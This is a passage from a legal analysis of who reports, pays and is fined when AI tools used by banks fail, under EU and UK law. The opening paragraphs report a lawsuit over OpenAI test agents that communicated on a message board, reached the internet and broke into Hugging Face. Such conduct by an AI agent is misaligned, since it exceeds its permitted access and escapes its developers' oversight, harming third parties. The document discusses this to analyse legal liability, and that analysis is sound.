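A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot and lost, but California's legislature has ruled the argument out in advance. OpenAI calls the suit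 "completely without merit".

### Could the bank sue the developer for negligence?

The bank can sue the developer for negligence without having a contract with it. The bank must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates.

Carelessness may be the easiest part to prove. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages on a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI resumed the tests, and the break-in followed within days. *When AI becomes the hacker*, a lawyers' commentary published by Mondaq, suggests that negligence may fit these facts better than the federal hacking law, which requires intent. OpenAI could answer that its agents exploited a software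 flaw nobody knew about, but the warning in May weakens that answer.

The bank must also know whom to sue. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* notes that Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the intrusion and still could not identify the model behind it. OpenAI provided that information. If a developer did not disclose its model's role, it might never face a claim.

The biggest obstacle for the bank is that it lost only money. In the United States, a company owes a general duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, but Lawfare, a legal publication, describes this as a duty to avoid harm to people and property. The bank suffered neither kind of harm, since its files turned out to be intact.

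An English court dealt with a very similar problem in the 1960s, in *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute*. The judge assumed that a virus had escaped from the institute's laboratory and infected nearby cattle. The authorities closed the local cattle markets, and auctioneers lost their income. The judge held that the institute owed a duty to the owners of the cattle but not to the auctioneers, whose loss was purely financial. Here, the platform corresponds to the cattle owners and the bank to the auctioneers.

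Courts apply this rule, which can seem harsh, because a developer cannot know in advance how many companies depend on a platform and could otherwise owe damages to all of them. If 10,000 companies had suspended a service and each could claim €60,000, one failed test would cost the developer €600 million.

German law also generally excludes purely financial loss, unless the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the claimant. The bank could argue that Article 55 is such a law, though a court might well decide that it protects the public as a whole. French law has no general bar on financial loss, but the bank would have to prove that its loss was direct and certain. Even an EU bank could not assume that European law would apply. EU rules normally apply the law of the country where the direct damage occurred, and the developer would argue that this was where the platform's servers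 stood. The Commission proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier but abandoned it in early 2025, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025).

Some writers would change the rules on negligence. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI is ultrahazardous. Let's treat it that way* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, where a company can owe compensation even if it took reasonable care. The bank would then not have to prove carelessness, but such rules usually cover only injury and property damage. Ramakrishnan, in an article on American law, proposes that courts award compensation for economic loss when a foundation model acts much like a person committing a serious wrong. Breaking into another company's computers would surely qualify. Even then, a bank that lost €60,000 might decide that suing a developer on another continent would cost more than it could win.

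## Reporting one failure to several authorities, and being punished by more than one

A bank has to work out whether it must report the failure, to whom and by when, long before it knows whether it can recover its losses. Under EU law, the answers depend largely on whether the failure counts as an incident under DORA, the AI Act or both.

### Two definitions of an incident

DORA defines an "ICT-related incident" as an event, or a series of linked events, that the bank did not plan and that both compromises the security of its network and information systems and harms either data or the bank's services. DORA takes the term "security" from NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, where it means the ability of systems to resist any event that may compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The loss of a data centre in a power cut therefore counts,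 even though no hacker caused it.

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm it causes. It is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). In draft guidance from September 2025, the Commission took a broad view of malfunctions. According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, they may include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime. The definition covers any AI system, but Article 73 requires reports only from providers of high-risk ones.

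Suppose three things go wrong at the EU bank in 2028, when the rules for credit tools will apply. The first two are the nine-hour cloud outage and the six weeks of wrong credit decisions, and the third is a data leak. Applicants send in their bank statements through an assistant that the bank has built into its credit tool. A fault in the bank's software mixes up the files. For one day the assistant shows 400 applicants another person's payments, and the tool assesses some of these applicants on the wrong income.

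| Event | ICT-related incident under DORA? | Serious incident under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-hour outage | Yes, because the model was unavailable | No, because the disruption was reversible |
| Six weeks of wrong credit decisions | Disputed | Yes, if they amount to discrimination |
| Leak through the credit assistant | Yes, because the data was confidential | Yes, because data protection is a fundamental right |

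If the leak had come from the bank's ordinary customer assistant, it would still fit both definitions, but the AI Act would not require a report because that assistant is not high-risk.

A small error may fit neither definition. Suppose the update had caused only 20 extra rejections, spread evenly across all groups. In its consultation on the draft guidance, the Commission asked for examples of infringements that interfere with protected rights "on a large scale", and 20 rejections would hardly qualify. AFME (2025), an association of banks and other financial firms, warned in its response that discrimination law and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may already cover what the AI Act calls an incident, even though those laws don't use the word.

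### Does a wrong answer compromise security?

Under DORA's definition, the bank must report its wrong credit decisions only if they both harmed its service and compromised the security of its systems. They clearly harmed its service, but it is much less clear that they compromised security, since every computer was running normally and no intruder was involved.

The case for reporting starts from the word "integrity", because the model turned correct bank statements into incorrect lists of debts, and those lists are data that the bank's systems processed. DORA also covers more than the availability of services. Its definition of digital operational resilience includes the "quality" of financial services, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the law. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) requires a bank counting the clients affected by an incident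 to include those who suffered harm as well as those who could not use the service.

The case against is that the definition has two conditions, and the first would mean little if every harmful output met it. The same Commission regulation describes a loss of integrity as a "non-authorised modification of data" that makes the data inaccurate or incomplete. The model did not modify the applicants' bank statements. It drew a bad conclusion from good data, as a loan officer might. Supervisors would also receive a great many reports if banks had to treat each bad conclusion as a possible security incident.

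The second argument is stronger when the bank chose the model, tested it and later found that it makes poor decisions. That is model risk, and the bank's systems did what the bank had approved. The argument is weaker when a supplier has changed the model without the bank's approval. If a faulty update made ordinary software misread transfers as loan repayments, most banks would probably treat it as a technology incident, and it is hard to see why a foundation model should be treated differently. The bank would be wise to report the credit case.

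### When an incident becomes major

DORA requires a bank to report only major incidents. Under the Commission's regulation, an incident is major if it affects critical services and passes at least two of the thresholds below. Critical services include any financial service that requires authorisation, which covers most of what a bank does.

| Criterion | Main thresholds |
|---|---|
| Clients | More than 10% of those using the service, or more than 100,000 |
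| Transactions | More than 10% of the daily average, by number or value |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, a likely breach of regulatory requirements, or a material loss of clients |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for a critical function |
| Geography | An effect in at least two EU countries |
| Data | Harm to data that affects the bank's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
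| Cost | More than €100,000 |

A successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses makes an incident major even if it meets no second threshold. The leak would therefore have been major if an attacker had tricked the credit assistant into revealing the files. The accidental leak is also major, because it puts the bank in breach of data-protection law, which meets both the data and reputation thresholds.

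These thresholds are low. A two-and-a-half-hour outage of a critical function counts as a major incident if one newspaper mentions it. This helps explain why so many of the major incidents that EU firms reported for 2025 did little harm to customers.

The nine-hour outage easily passes the duration threshold and probably the geographical one, because the developer's failed region served customers across Europe. In the credit case, the 1,800 extra rejections were 3% of applications, well below the client threshold. But the errors lasted six weeks and probably broke discrimination law, so they pass the thresholds for duration and reputation. If the wrong decisions count as an ICT-related incident, they are a major one.

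### One leak, three sets of deadlines

The leak is the best example of overlapping reports because it triggers reporting duties under DORA, the AI Act and the GDPR. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets DORA's deadlines. The bank must send an initial notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the notification, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate one. Under the GDPR, the bank must report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 73 of the AI Act usually allows up to 15 days.

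Suppose the bank discovers the leak at 9:00 on Monday 6 March 2028, classifies it as major at 11:00, and files every report right at its deadline.

| Deadline | Report | Recipient | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 March, 15:00 | Initial notification | Financial supervisor | DORA |
| Thursday 9 March, 9:00 | Data-breach notification | Data-protection authority | GDPR |
| Thursday 9 March, 15:00 | Intermediate report | Financial supervisor | DORA |
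| Tuesday 21 March | Serious-incident report | Financial supervisor, enforcing the AI Act | AI Act |
| Monday 10 April, 12:00 | Final report | Financial supervisor | DORA |

The final report would be due on Sunday 9 April, so the bank has until noon the next day. Banks get no such extension for the first two DORA reports.

The bank should not wait until 21 March, because the AI Act requires the provider to report as soon as it has established that the system probably caused the incident, and here that is obvious on the first day. The limit falls to two days if the breach harms people across several EU countries, and to ten days if someone may have died because of the system. The bank must also tell the 400 people whose data it exposed if the leak puts them at high risk, and showing someone's payments to a stranger very likely does.

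If a vendor built the tool, the vendor files the AI Act report, but the bank must inform the vendor immediately. In the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

All these deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the problem. A bank that tests its credit tool every night would discover the bad update on the first night and might have to report it the next day. A bank that tests nothing can take six weeks to notice and still report on time, though it may face a penalty for poor monitoring.

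Taylor Wessing also notes that nobody may alter the AI system in a way that could affect the later investigation of its causes until the authorities have been informed. This is awkward for a bank that rents its model, because it can switch off the tool and keep the logs but can't stop the developer from replacing the faulty version. A contract requiring the developer to keep each old version for a few months would preserve the evidence.

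### How much double reporting the law removes

Under Article 73(9) of the AI Act, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law must report only breaches of fundamental rights for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. The European Commission's draft guidance treats DORA as an equivalent law. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals and privacy violations as examples of what financial firms must still report.

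The relief saves a bank with a credit tool very little work. It covers deaths, damaged property and disrupted infrastructure, which such tools rarely cause. It does not cover discrimination and privacy breaches, which are the most likely failures. A software vendor that DORA does not cover gets no relief, even if all its customers are banks. DORA's reporting rules also do not change the GDPR's duties, so the bank has to notify the data-protection authority separately.

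The better argument for keeping the AI Act report is that it contains different information. A DORA report describes affected services, recovery and costs, while an authority investigating discrimination needs to know which applicants the tool rejected and why. But both reports normally go to the same financial supervisor, which could accept one form with an extra page.

### The EU's proposed single reporting point

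In November 2025 the Commission proposed that companies report incidents through one website for the whole EU. The law firm Alston & Bird says ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would manage it. A company would file once, and the website would send the report to each authority entitled to it. The same proposal would extend the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches from 72 to 96 hours and require reports only of breaches likely to create a high risk.

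Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists the laws that the platform would cover, which include DORA, NIS2 and the GDPR but not the AI Act. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European association, asks legislators to add the AI Act. Without that change, the bank would still have to file its AI Act report on the leak separately.

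Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several member states opposed an EU platform, which they considered too complex and a possible risk to national security. The second concern is reasonable, since a database of unrepaired weaknesses at Europe's banks and power companies would be an attractive target. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' common position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want an entry point in each country instead of an EU platform, with more harmonised rules for notifications. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position, so negotiations on the final text could not begin.

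National entry points would help a bank that operates in one country, but a bank with customers in six might still have to use several. Thresholds and deadlines would still differ under either version, and deciding whether an event counts as an incident is often harder than filling in the form.

### The UK's new reporting rules

The UK subsidiary will have a simpler system from 18 March 2027, when new rules on reporting operational incidents and important supplier arrangements take effect. The FCA's *PS26/2* (2026), published in March, contains the final rules, which the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England designed as a single regime. TLT's *New operational incident reporting rules for banks and CRR firms* explains that the rules cover cyber-attacks, technology outages, supplier failures and data breaches that meet the regulators' thresholds, and that firms report in phases.

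Firms must also tell the regulators about material supplier arrangements that are new or significantly changed, and submit a register of material arrangements every year, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on operational incident and third-party reporting*. The registers should help the regulators see, before a developer fails, how many banks depend on it.

Until then, the subsidiary follows a more general duty to tell its regulators anything they would reasonably expect to be told. That duty will continue alongside the new rules. It avoids much of the EU's argument over wrong answers, because regulators would surely expect to hear that a credit tool had wrongly rejected 1,800 people, whether or not that counts as an operational incident. The subsidiary must also report a personal data breach to the UK's data-protection regulator, normally within 72 hours.

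### Who supervises the bank, the tool and the model

Under Article 74 of the AI Act, a bank's financial supervisor normally also enforces the Act's rules for high-risk systems that the bank provides or uses in its financial services. A country may choose another authority if that authority coordinates with the supervisor. The supervisor already knows the bank and can examine an AI credit tool alongside the bank's lending, though it may have few staff who understand discrimination by AI.

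The Commission's AI Office supervises foundation models. Under DORA, one of the three European Supervisory Authorities leads the oversight of each supplier that the EU has designated as critical. These authorities coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and markets.

The European Union's July 2026 amendments made the AI Office the sole supervisor of an AI system when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the foundation model beneath it. The exception is systems that financial institutions provide, to the extent that Article 74 puts them under the financial supervisor. Who supervises a credit tool's provider therefore depends on who built the tool.

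| Who built the credit tool | Supervisor of the tool's provider | Supervisor of the bank's use of it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank, on the developer's model | Financial supervisor | Financial supervisor |
| An independent vendor, on the developer's model | Probably the national AI authority | Financial supervisor |
| The developer, on its own model | AI Office | Financial supervisor |

In the last row, information may reach the bank's supervisor slowly. The developer reports a serious incident to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. If that country is Ireland and the bank is German, the amendments do not expressly require anyone to forward the report to the bank's supervisor. The German authority can ask the AI Office to look into the developer, but the AI Office has up to four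 months to say whether it will act. Under the amendments, information that the AI Office collects with its investigative powers can be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a financial supervisor would have trouble using it to prove a breach of DORA.

The bank can help its supervisor through its intermediate DORA report. There it must state whether it has reported the incident to other authorities, and it can attach whatever the developer has told it.

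### How large the penalties can be

| Rules | Who pays | Who decides | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, duties of banks | Bank | Financial supervisor | Each country sets its own |
| EU banking law, poor governance | Bank | Financial supervisor | 10% of yearly net turnover |
| AI Act, main duties for high-risk systems | Bank or vendor | Financial supervisor or national AI authority | €15 million or 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
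| AI Act, duties for foundation models | Developer | Commission | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
| GDPR, fairness and accuracy | Bank, or a vendor that controls the data | Data-protection authority | €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher |
| GDPR, late notice of a data breach | Bank, or a vendor that controls the data | Data-protection authority | €10 million or 2%, whichever is higher |
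| DORA, oversight of critical suppliers | Supplier | Lead European Supervisory Authority | 1% of average daily worldwide turnover, per day |
| UK resilience and conduct rules | UK subsidiary | FCA and PRA | No limit |

The daily penalty under DORA can add up to much less than a single fine under the AI Act. A supplier with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion takes in €100 million on an average day, so a daily penalty of 1% is €1 million. The text on Springlex, a website that reproduces the law, limits the penalty to six months. The supplier would then have paid about €183 million, or 0.5% of its yearly turnover. A single fine of 3% under the AI Act could reach €1.095 billion.

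The AI Act's fine punishes a breach, while DORA's daily penalty is meant to make a critical supplier cooperate with its overseer by handing over information, accepting inspections and reporting what it has done about the overseer's recommendations. The daily penalty can begin only after the supplier has had at least 30 days to comply. A cloud provider whose neglect caused the nine-hour outage would pay nothing under this rule if it met these demands on time.

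The July amendments created a stronger version of this power for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The AI Office can enforce its orders with daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which would be €5 million a day for the same supplier. The amendments set no six-month limit. This power does not extend to a bank's own credit tool.

A bank that fails to report a serious incident may be punished less severely than one whose tool is inaccurate. The AI Act's list of breaches that carry the 3% maximum fine does not include Article 73, the reporting duty, so national law sets the penalty for failing to report. By contrast, the AI Office can now fine the companies it supervises up to the 3% maximum for breaching any applicable provision.

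### Can two authorities fine the bank for the same failure?

Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence once a decision is final. This rule, known as *ne bis in idem*, can also cover regulators' fines, because EU judges look at what a penalty is for and how severe it is, whatever national law calls it. A large fine meant to punish and deter will usually fall under the rule, but an order to repair a credit tool or compensate customers will not.

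On 22 March 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained the rule in two competition cases. In the first, *bpost*, the Belgian postal regulator had fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million for a discount system it considered discriminatory. A court annulled that fine. The competition authority meanwhile fined bpost €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position through the same discounts.

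The Court compared the facts of the two cases, not the names of the offences. If the facts are essentially the same, the second case is a repetition, even if the company won the first. But the Court allowed an exception when the two laws pursue different legitimate aims. For the exception to apply, clear rules must let the company foresee that it could face both cases and that the authorities will coordinate. The authorities must then do so and act close together in time, and the combined penalties must not exceed what the seriousness of the offences justifies.

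Michal Bobek, the Court's adviser in both cases, had proposed a different test, under which two cases would count as the same only if the laws also protected the same interest. A second authority with a different aim could then have freely brought its own case. The Court's test is better for companies because such an authority has to justify the second case.

The second judgment, *Nordzucker*, concerned two German sugar producers that Germany's competition authority had fined for taking part in a cartel. It fined Südzucker €195.5 million and Nordzucker much less, because Nordzucker had cooperated with the investigation. Austria's authority then pursued both companies over a telephone call about the Austrian market, though it sought a fine only from Südzucker. The German decision had also mentioned that call. Both authorities were enforcing the same competition rules for the same purpose,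 so the exception from *bpost* could not apply. Austria could proceed only if the German decision had not already dealt with the cartel's effects in Austria.

Now suppose the data-protection authority fines the bank €2 million because its credit tool recorded family support as debt. After that decision becomes final, the financial supervisor wants to fine the bank €3 million under the AI Act because the tool was inaccurate. The company, the tool, the six weeks and the applicants are all the same, so the second fine would probably punish the bank again for the same facts.

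The supervisor would have a fair chance of justifying it, because the GDPR protects people's control over their data, while the AI Act sets technical standards for a dangerous kind of product. But both laws also protect people from unfair automated decisions, and the bank could argue that this is the real aim of both fines. The AI Act requires authorities to take account of earlier fines under other laws for the same conduct, and the July amendments require authorities that enforce the AI Act to cooperate closely with those that protect fundamental rights. If €4 million is a fair penalty for the whole failure, the supervisor should impose no more than €2 million.

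The bank would still have a strong objection to the second fine if the supervisor waited two years and then began a separate investigation without consulting the data-protection authority. The amendments address this danger most directly for very large online platforms. The amendments' recitals say authorities should exchange views regularly and keep the total of all fines proportionate. Banks should have equally explicit guidance, because the EBA found that their duties overlap in so many places.

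The supervisor could also fine the bank for something else, such as making a false statement about the tool's accuracy before launch. That is different conduct, so the rule would probably not apply.

*Nordzucker* matters more if the bank uses the tool in several countries. If the German and Austrian supervisors both enforce the AI Act over the same update, a second fine in Austria would be unlawful if the German fine already covers the rejected applicants there, but the Austrian supervisor may fine the bank if the German fine covers only applicants in Germany. A supervisor that wants to punish breaches of both banking law and the AI Act can avoid most of these difficulties by dealing with both in one decision.

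The rule protects only the company that has already faced a final decision. A fine on the bank would not stop the Commission from fining the developer over the same update. The Charter would also not protect the UK subsidiary, which is a separate company outside the EU. The FCA and the PRA could both fine that subsidiary over one failure, as they did with TSB and Raphaels.

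## Who pays: contracts, product liability and customers' claims

A fine on the bank would not compensate the 1,800 people who were refused loans because of the update. They need their own claims against the bank, and the bank needs a claim against the developer if it wants to recover what it pays them. Nobody has a general right to borrow. France's highest civil court held in 2006 that a bank is always free to refuse credit and need not justify its decision. A rejected applicant therefore has to find a law that makes the refusal unlawful and also entitles her to compensation.

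### Which breaches give a customer a claim

Many of the rules the bank may have broken do not help her. The HCJP is a Paris committee of lawyers, bankers, academics and officials that studies financial law. Its paper *The Legal and Regulatory Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the AI Act and DORA impose duties and penalties but do not compensate people for their losses.

| Rule | Can a customer claim compensation for the breach itself? |
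|---|---|
| DORA | No express right |
| AI Act | No express right, but anyone can complain to the authority |
| GDPR and its UK version | Yes, if the breach caused damage |
| EU and UK discrimination law | Yes |
| Consumer Duty | No |
| FCA's detailed rules on consumer credit | Often, if the breach caused a loss |
| PRA's rules | Only where the PRA has created such a right |

In the UK, a private person who suffers a loss because a firm broke an FCA rule can usually sue the firm, unless the FCA has excluded that right. In 2022, the FCA decided not to allow such claims under the Consumer Duty. The FCA's creditworthiness rules help little here because, like the EU's, they mainly guard against unaffordable loans.

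The HCJP sees nothing to stop a claimant from using a breach of the AI Act to show that a company was at fault under ordinary civil law. A French applicant who was refused a loan could argue, for example, that the bank declared a 2% error rate and let the actual rate reach 5%. She would still have to prove a loss. If she wanted €10,000 for three years and had to borrow at 12% instead of 8%, the refusal cost her about €676 in extra interest. If she borrowed nothing, she may have no financial loss that she can prove.

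Data-protection law is more promising, because the bank's record of her debts was inaccurate and compensation can also cover distress. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach alone does not entitle someone to compensation, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The bank can avoid liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible. She could also sue the developer if it handled her data for the bank and broke its own duties. The liability cap in the bank's contract would not bind her, because she never signed it.

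Discrimination law probably offers the largest awards. Under an EU directive from 2000, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest ethnic discrimination, the company has to disprove it. Identifying the ethnic group is difficult. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled on a case against a Danish lender, Jyske Finans, which had demanded extra proof of identity from a customer born in Bosnia. The Court held that a country of birth does not by itself identify an ethnic group, and that a claimant must show a disadvantage to a particular one. The bank could likewise argue that sending money abroad does not identify an ethnic group, since people from many groups do it. An applicant with Turkish parents would have a stronger case if she showed that the tool rejected people of Turkish origin unusually often, but the bank doesn't record ethnicity, so she would need an expert to estimate it.

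British law is more favourable to claimants on another point. In the *Essop* case, also from 2017, civil servants challenged a promotion test that ethnic-minority candidates failed more often, for reasons nobody could identify. The UK Supreme Court held that the civil servants didn't have to explain why the test put their group at a disadvantage. That ruling would help customers who can't tell why an opaque model disadvantages their group. However, when indirect discrimination was unintentional, a British court must consider other remedies before it awards damages.

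### Proving that the model caused the refusal

In the six weeks after the update, the bank rejected about 19,800 applications, 1,800 of them because of the update. If an applicant knows only that the bank turned her down, the chance that the update caused her rejection is therefore about one in eleven. She needs the bank's explanation, and preferably its logs, to find out more.

If the logs show that the rejected applicant met the bank's criteria, that is enough for her claim against the bank, because a wrongful rejection is the bank's mistake whichever version of the model made it. The bank's claim against the developer is harder to prove, because the old version also made mistakes and might have rejected her too.

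| Applicants | Wrongful rejections in six weeks | Caused by the update | Share caused by the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly send money abroad | 1,320 | 1,080 | 82% |
| Everyone else | 1,680 | 720 | 43% |
| All | 3,000 | 1,800 | 60% |

Civil courts in England treat a fact as proved if it is more likely than not to be true. On these figures alone, the bank could show that the update probably caused an applicant's rejection only if the applicant sends money abroad. Courts are wary of deciding individual cases on statistics, so the bank would be much safer rerunning each application on the old version of the model, if the developer has kept it.

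### The ombudsman and group claims

Few people will go to court over €676. In the UK, a rejected applicant can complain to the bank, which normally has eight weeks to answer, and then take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances, and can take the Consumer Duty into account. The ombudsman can demand the bank's records, so the applicant doesn't need to understand the model. If the applicant accepts the decision, it binds the bank.

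The ombudsman respects a lender's commercial judgment about whom to lend to, but that is a weak defence for a lender that misread someone's bank statements. The award would probably be the extra interest plus a few hundred pounds for distress. The bank also pays a fee for most cases, which could exceed the award, so it has a good reason to settle early. The ombudsman has no power over a developer that is not an authorised financial firm. EU countries have similar schemes for consumer credit, but some can only recommend a settlement.

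A successful complaint by one customer doesn't help those who never complain. EU law lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people, and the HCJP notes that this covers breaches of the AI Act. It expects the change to increase companies' exposure significantly, particularly where outside investors fund the claims. An organisation that obtained the bank's logs could identify all the wrongful rejections in a single case. It would still need a legal basis for compensation, so it would probably combine the AI Act with data-protection or discrimination law.

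### Software as a product

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for the harm a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) rewrites the EU's version of this law and extends it to software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet.

A company that develops a product, whether for sale or for its own use, counts as its manufacturer, as does one that sells someone else's product under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit tool is therefore the manufacturer. If the bank buys the tool, the vendor is the manufacturer, but the HCJP raises the possibility that the bank could become the manufacturer by substantially modifying the tool, for instance by training it further on local data.

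The developer can be liable too, as the manufacturer of a defective component. It could defend itself by proving that the defect came from the design of the bank's tool and not from the model. Under the directive, it could not argue that the model was sound when first released if an update within its control caused the defect. If the developer is outside the EU, an injured person can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

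The rules on evidence would help customers a great deal. Once a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same after an obvious malfunction, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works.

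Suppose the bank's app stores customers' private documents, and after an update its AI assistant deletes one customer's family records. She shows the court that the files disappeared on the day of the update, and the court orders the bank to produce its logs. If the bank refuses, the court presumes a defect. She can then recover the cost of restoring the records, and no clause in the bank's terms can limit the amount. If the bank and the developer are both liable, she can claim the whole sum from either.

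### Why a refused loan falls outside the directive

The rejected applicants get none of this help, because the directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Under its recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not by themselves trigger liability.

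| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Extra interest on a more expensive loan | No, purely financial |
| Discrimination in the credit decision | No |
| Bank statements shown to a stranger | No, a leak does not destroy or corrupt data |
| £4,800 an agent paid to a builder | No, purely financial |
| Medically certified depression after a refusal | Possibly |
| Private files deleted by the bank's assistant | Yes, unless the customer can get them back at no cost |

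Even the applicant with depression would have trouble proving that the credit tool was defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a tool that misjudges a borrower is inaccurate but not obviously unsafe. She might argue that the AI Act's accuracy requirement is a safety rule. The bank would reply that legislators did not write that requirement to prevent depression.

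The usual reason for excluding purely financial loss, fear of unlimited claims, is weak here because the bank has a list of everyone it rejected. A better reason for excluding refused loans is that product liability could make a bank compensate even the 2% of wrongful rejections that it made before the update, despite good testing. A lender whose human loan officers made the same mistakes would owe nothing under that law. A rule based on fault suits credit decisions better, provided that applicants can get the evidence to prove fault.

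### How many countries have adopted it

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished with less than four months to go. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had shown no public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December, as Nicolas reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). At least four of the 27 countries are ready, and others may have followed during the autumn.

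A directive normally cannot bind a private company until a country adopts it into national law, so a customer in a country that misses the deadline would have to sue the bank under the old rules. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland must adopt the directive too, so the UK subsidiary's customers there could have better product liability rights than its customers in England.

The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. An older credit tool stays under the old law until someone substantially modifies it, and an update can count as a substantial modification.

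National laws will also differ. For example, countries can choose whether to allow a defence that frees a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that have kept the defence in their laws or drafts, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft leaves it out. A developer whose model nobody fully understands has a weaker defence if any test would have revealed the defect, even if its cause is unknown.

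### The directive the Commission withdrew

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped the rejected applicants more. It would have made existing fault-based claims easier to prove, without creating a new right to compensation. A court could have ordered the company behind a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. If the claimant showed that the company was at fault and that the fault had probably influenced the system's output, the court could have presumed that the fault caused the output.

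An applicant could have used the first rule to obtain the bank's logs and test results, and the second to link the missing nightly test to the bank's decision to refuse her. She would still have needed a national law that covered her type of loss. Under Germany's rule against claims for purely financial loss, the proposal might have changed little unless she could also claim discrimination or a breach of another protected right.

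The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice followed on 6 October. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, argued that the directive would have fragmented the rules across member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her objection is strange, because without the directive claimants depend even more on 27 different national laws.

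The HCJP called the withdrawal of the proposed directive regrettable, although its working group included lawyers from several large French banks, which the directive would have made easier to sue. It valued the link the directive would have made between the AI Act's duties and compensation. EU law currently gives its best tools for proving a claim to the customer whose files were deleted, which is comparatively easy to prove, but not to the applicant whom a model rejected.

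### What the supplier's contract gives back

Suppose the bank compensates everyone affected by the update. It pays each of the 1,800 applicants €700 for extra interest, and gives the 1,080 who send money abroad another €5,000 each for discrimination.

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra interest, 1,800 people | €1.26 million |
| Discrimination, 1,080 people | €5.40 million |
| Reviewing about 19,800 rejected applications and making payments | €2.34 million |
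| Total | €9.00 million |

The bank pays the developer €600,000 a year, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. Even if the developer accepts all the blame, the bank recovers €600,000 and bears the other €8.4 million, or 93% of the loss.

A cap of this size is realistic. The standard business terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services published in 2025 limited each company's liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Large banks often start from these terms and negotiate their own agreements, which stay confidential. DORA requires many of the contract's clauses but sets no minimum for the supplier's liability.

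The cap may not even matter, because the bank must first show that the developer broke a promise.

| Clause | Common position in the 2025 terms | Effect on the bank's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | No promise that the model's answers are accurate | The wrong answers alone are not a breach |
| Excluded losses | No liability for lost profits or indirect losses | The developer may call the compensation an indirect loss |
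| Indemnity | Supplier covers certain claims over intellectual property | Discrimination claims are not covered |
| Limits on use | Developers require human review of certain financial decisions | An employee who confirms in seconds may put the bank in breach |

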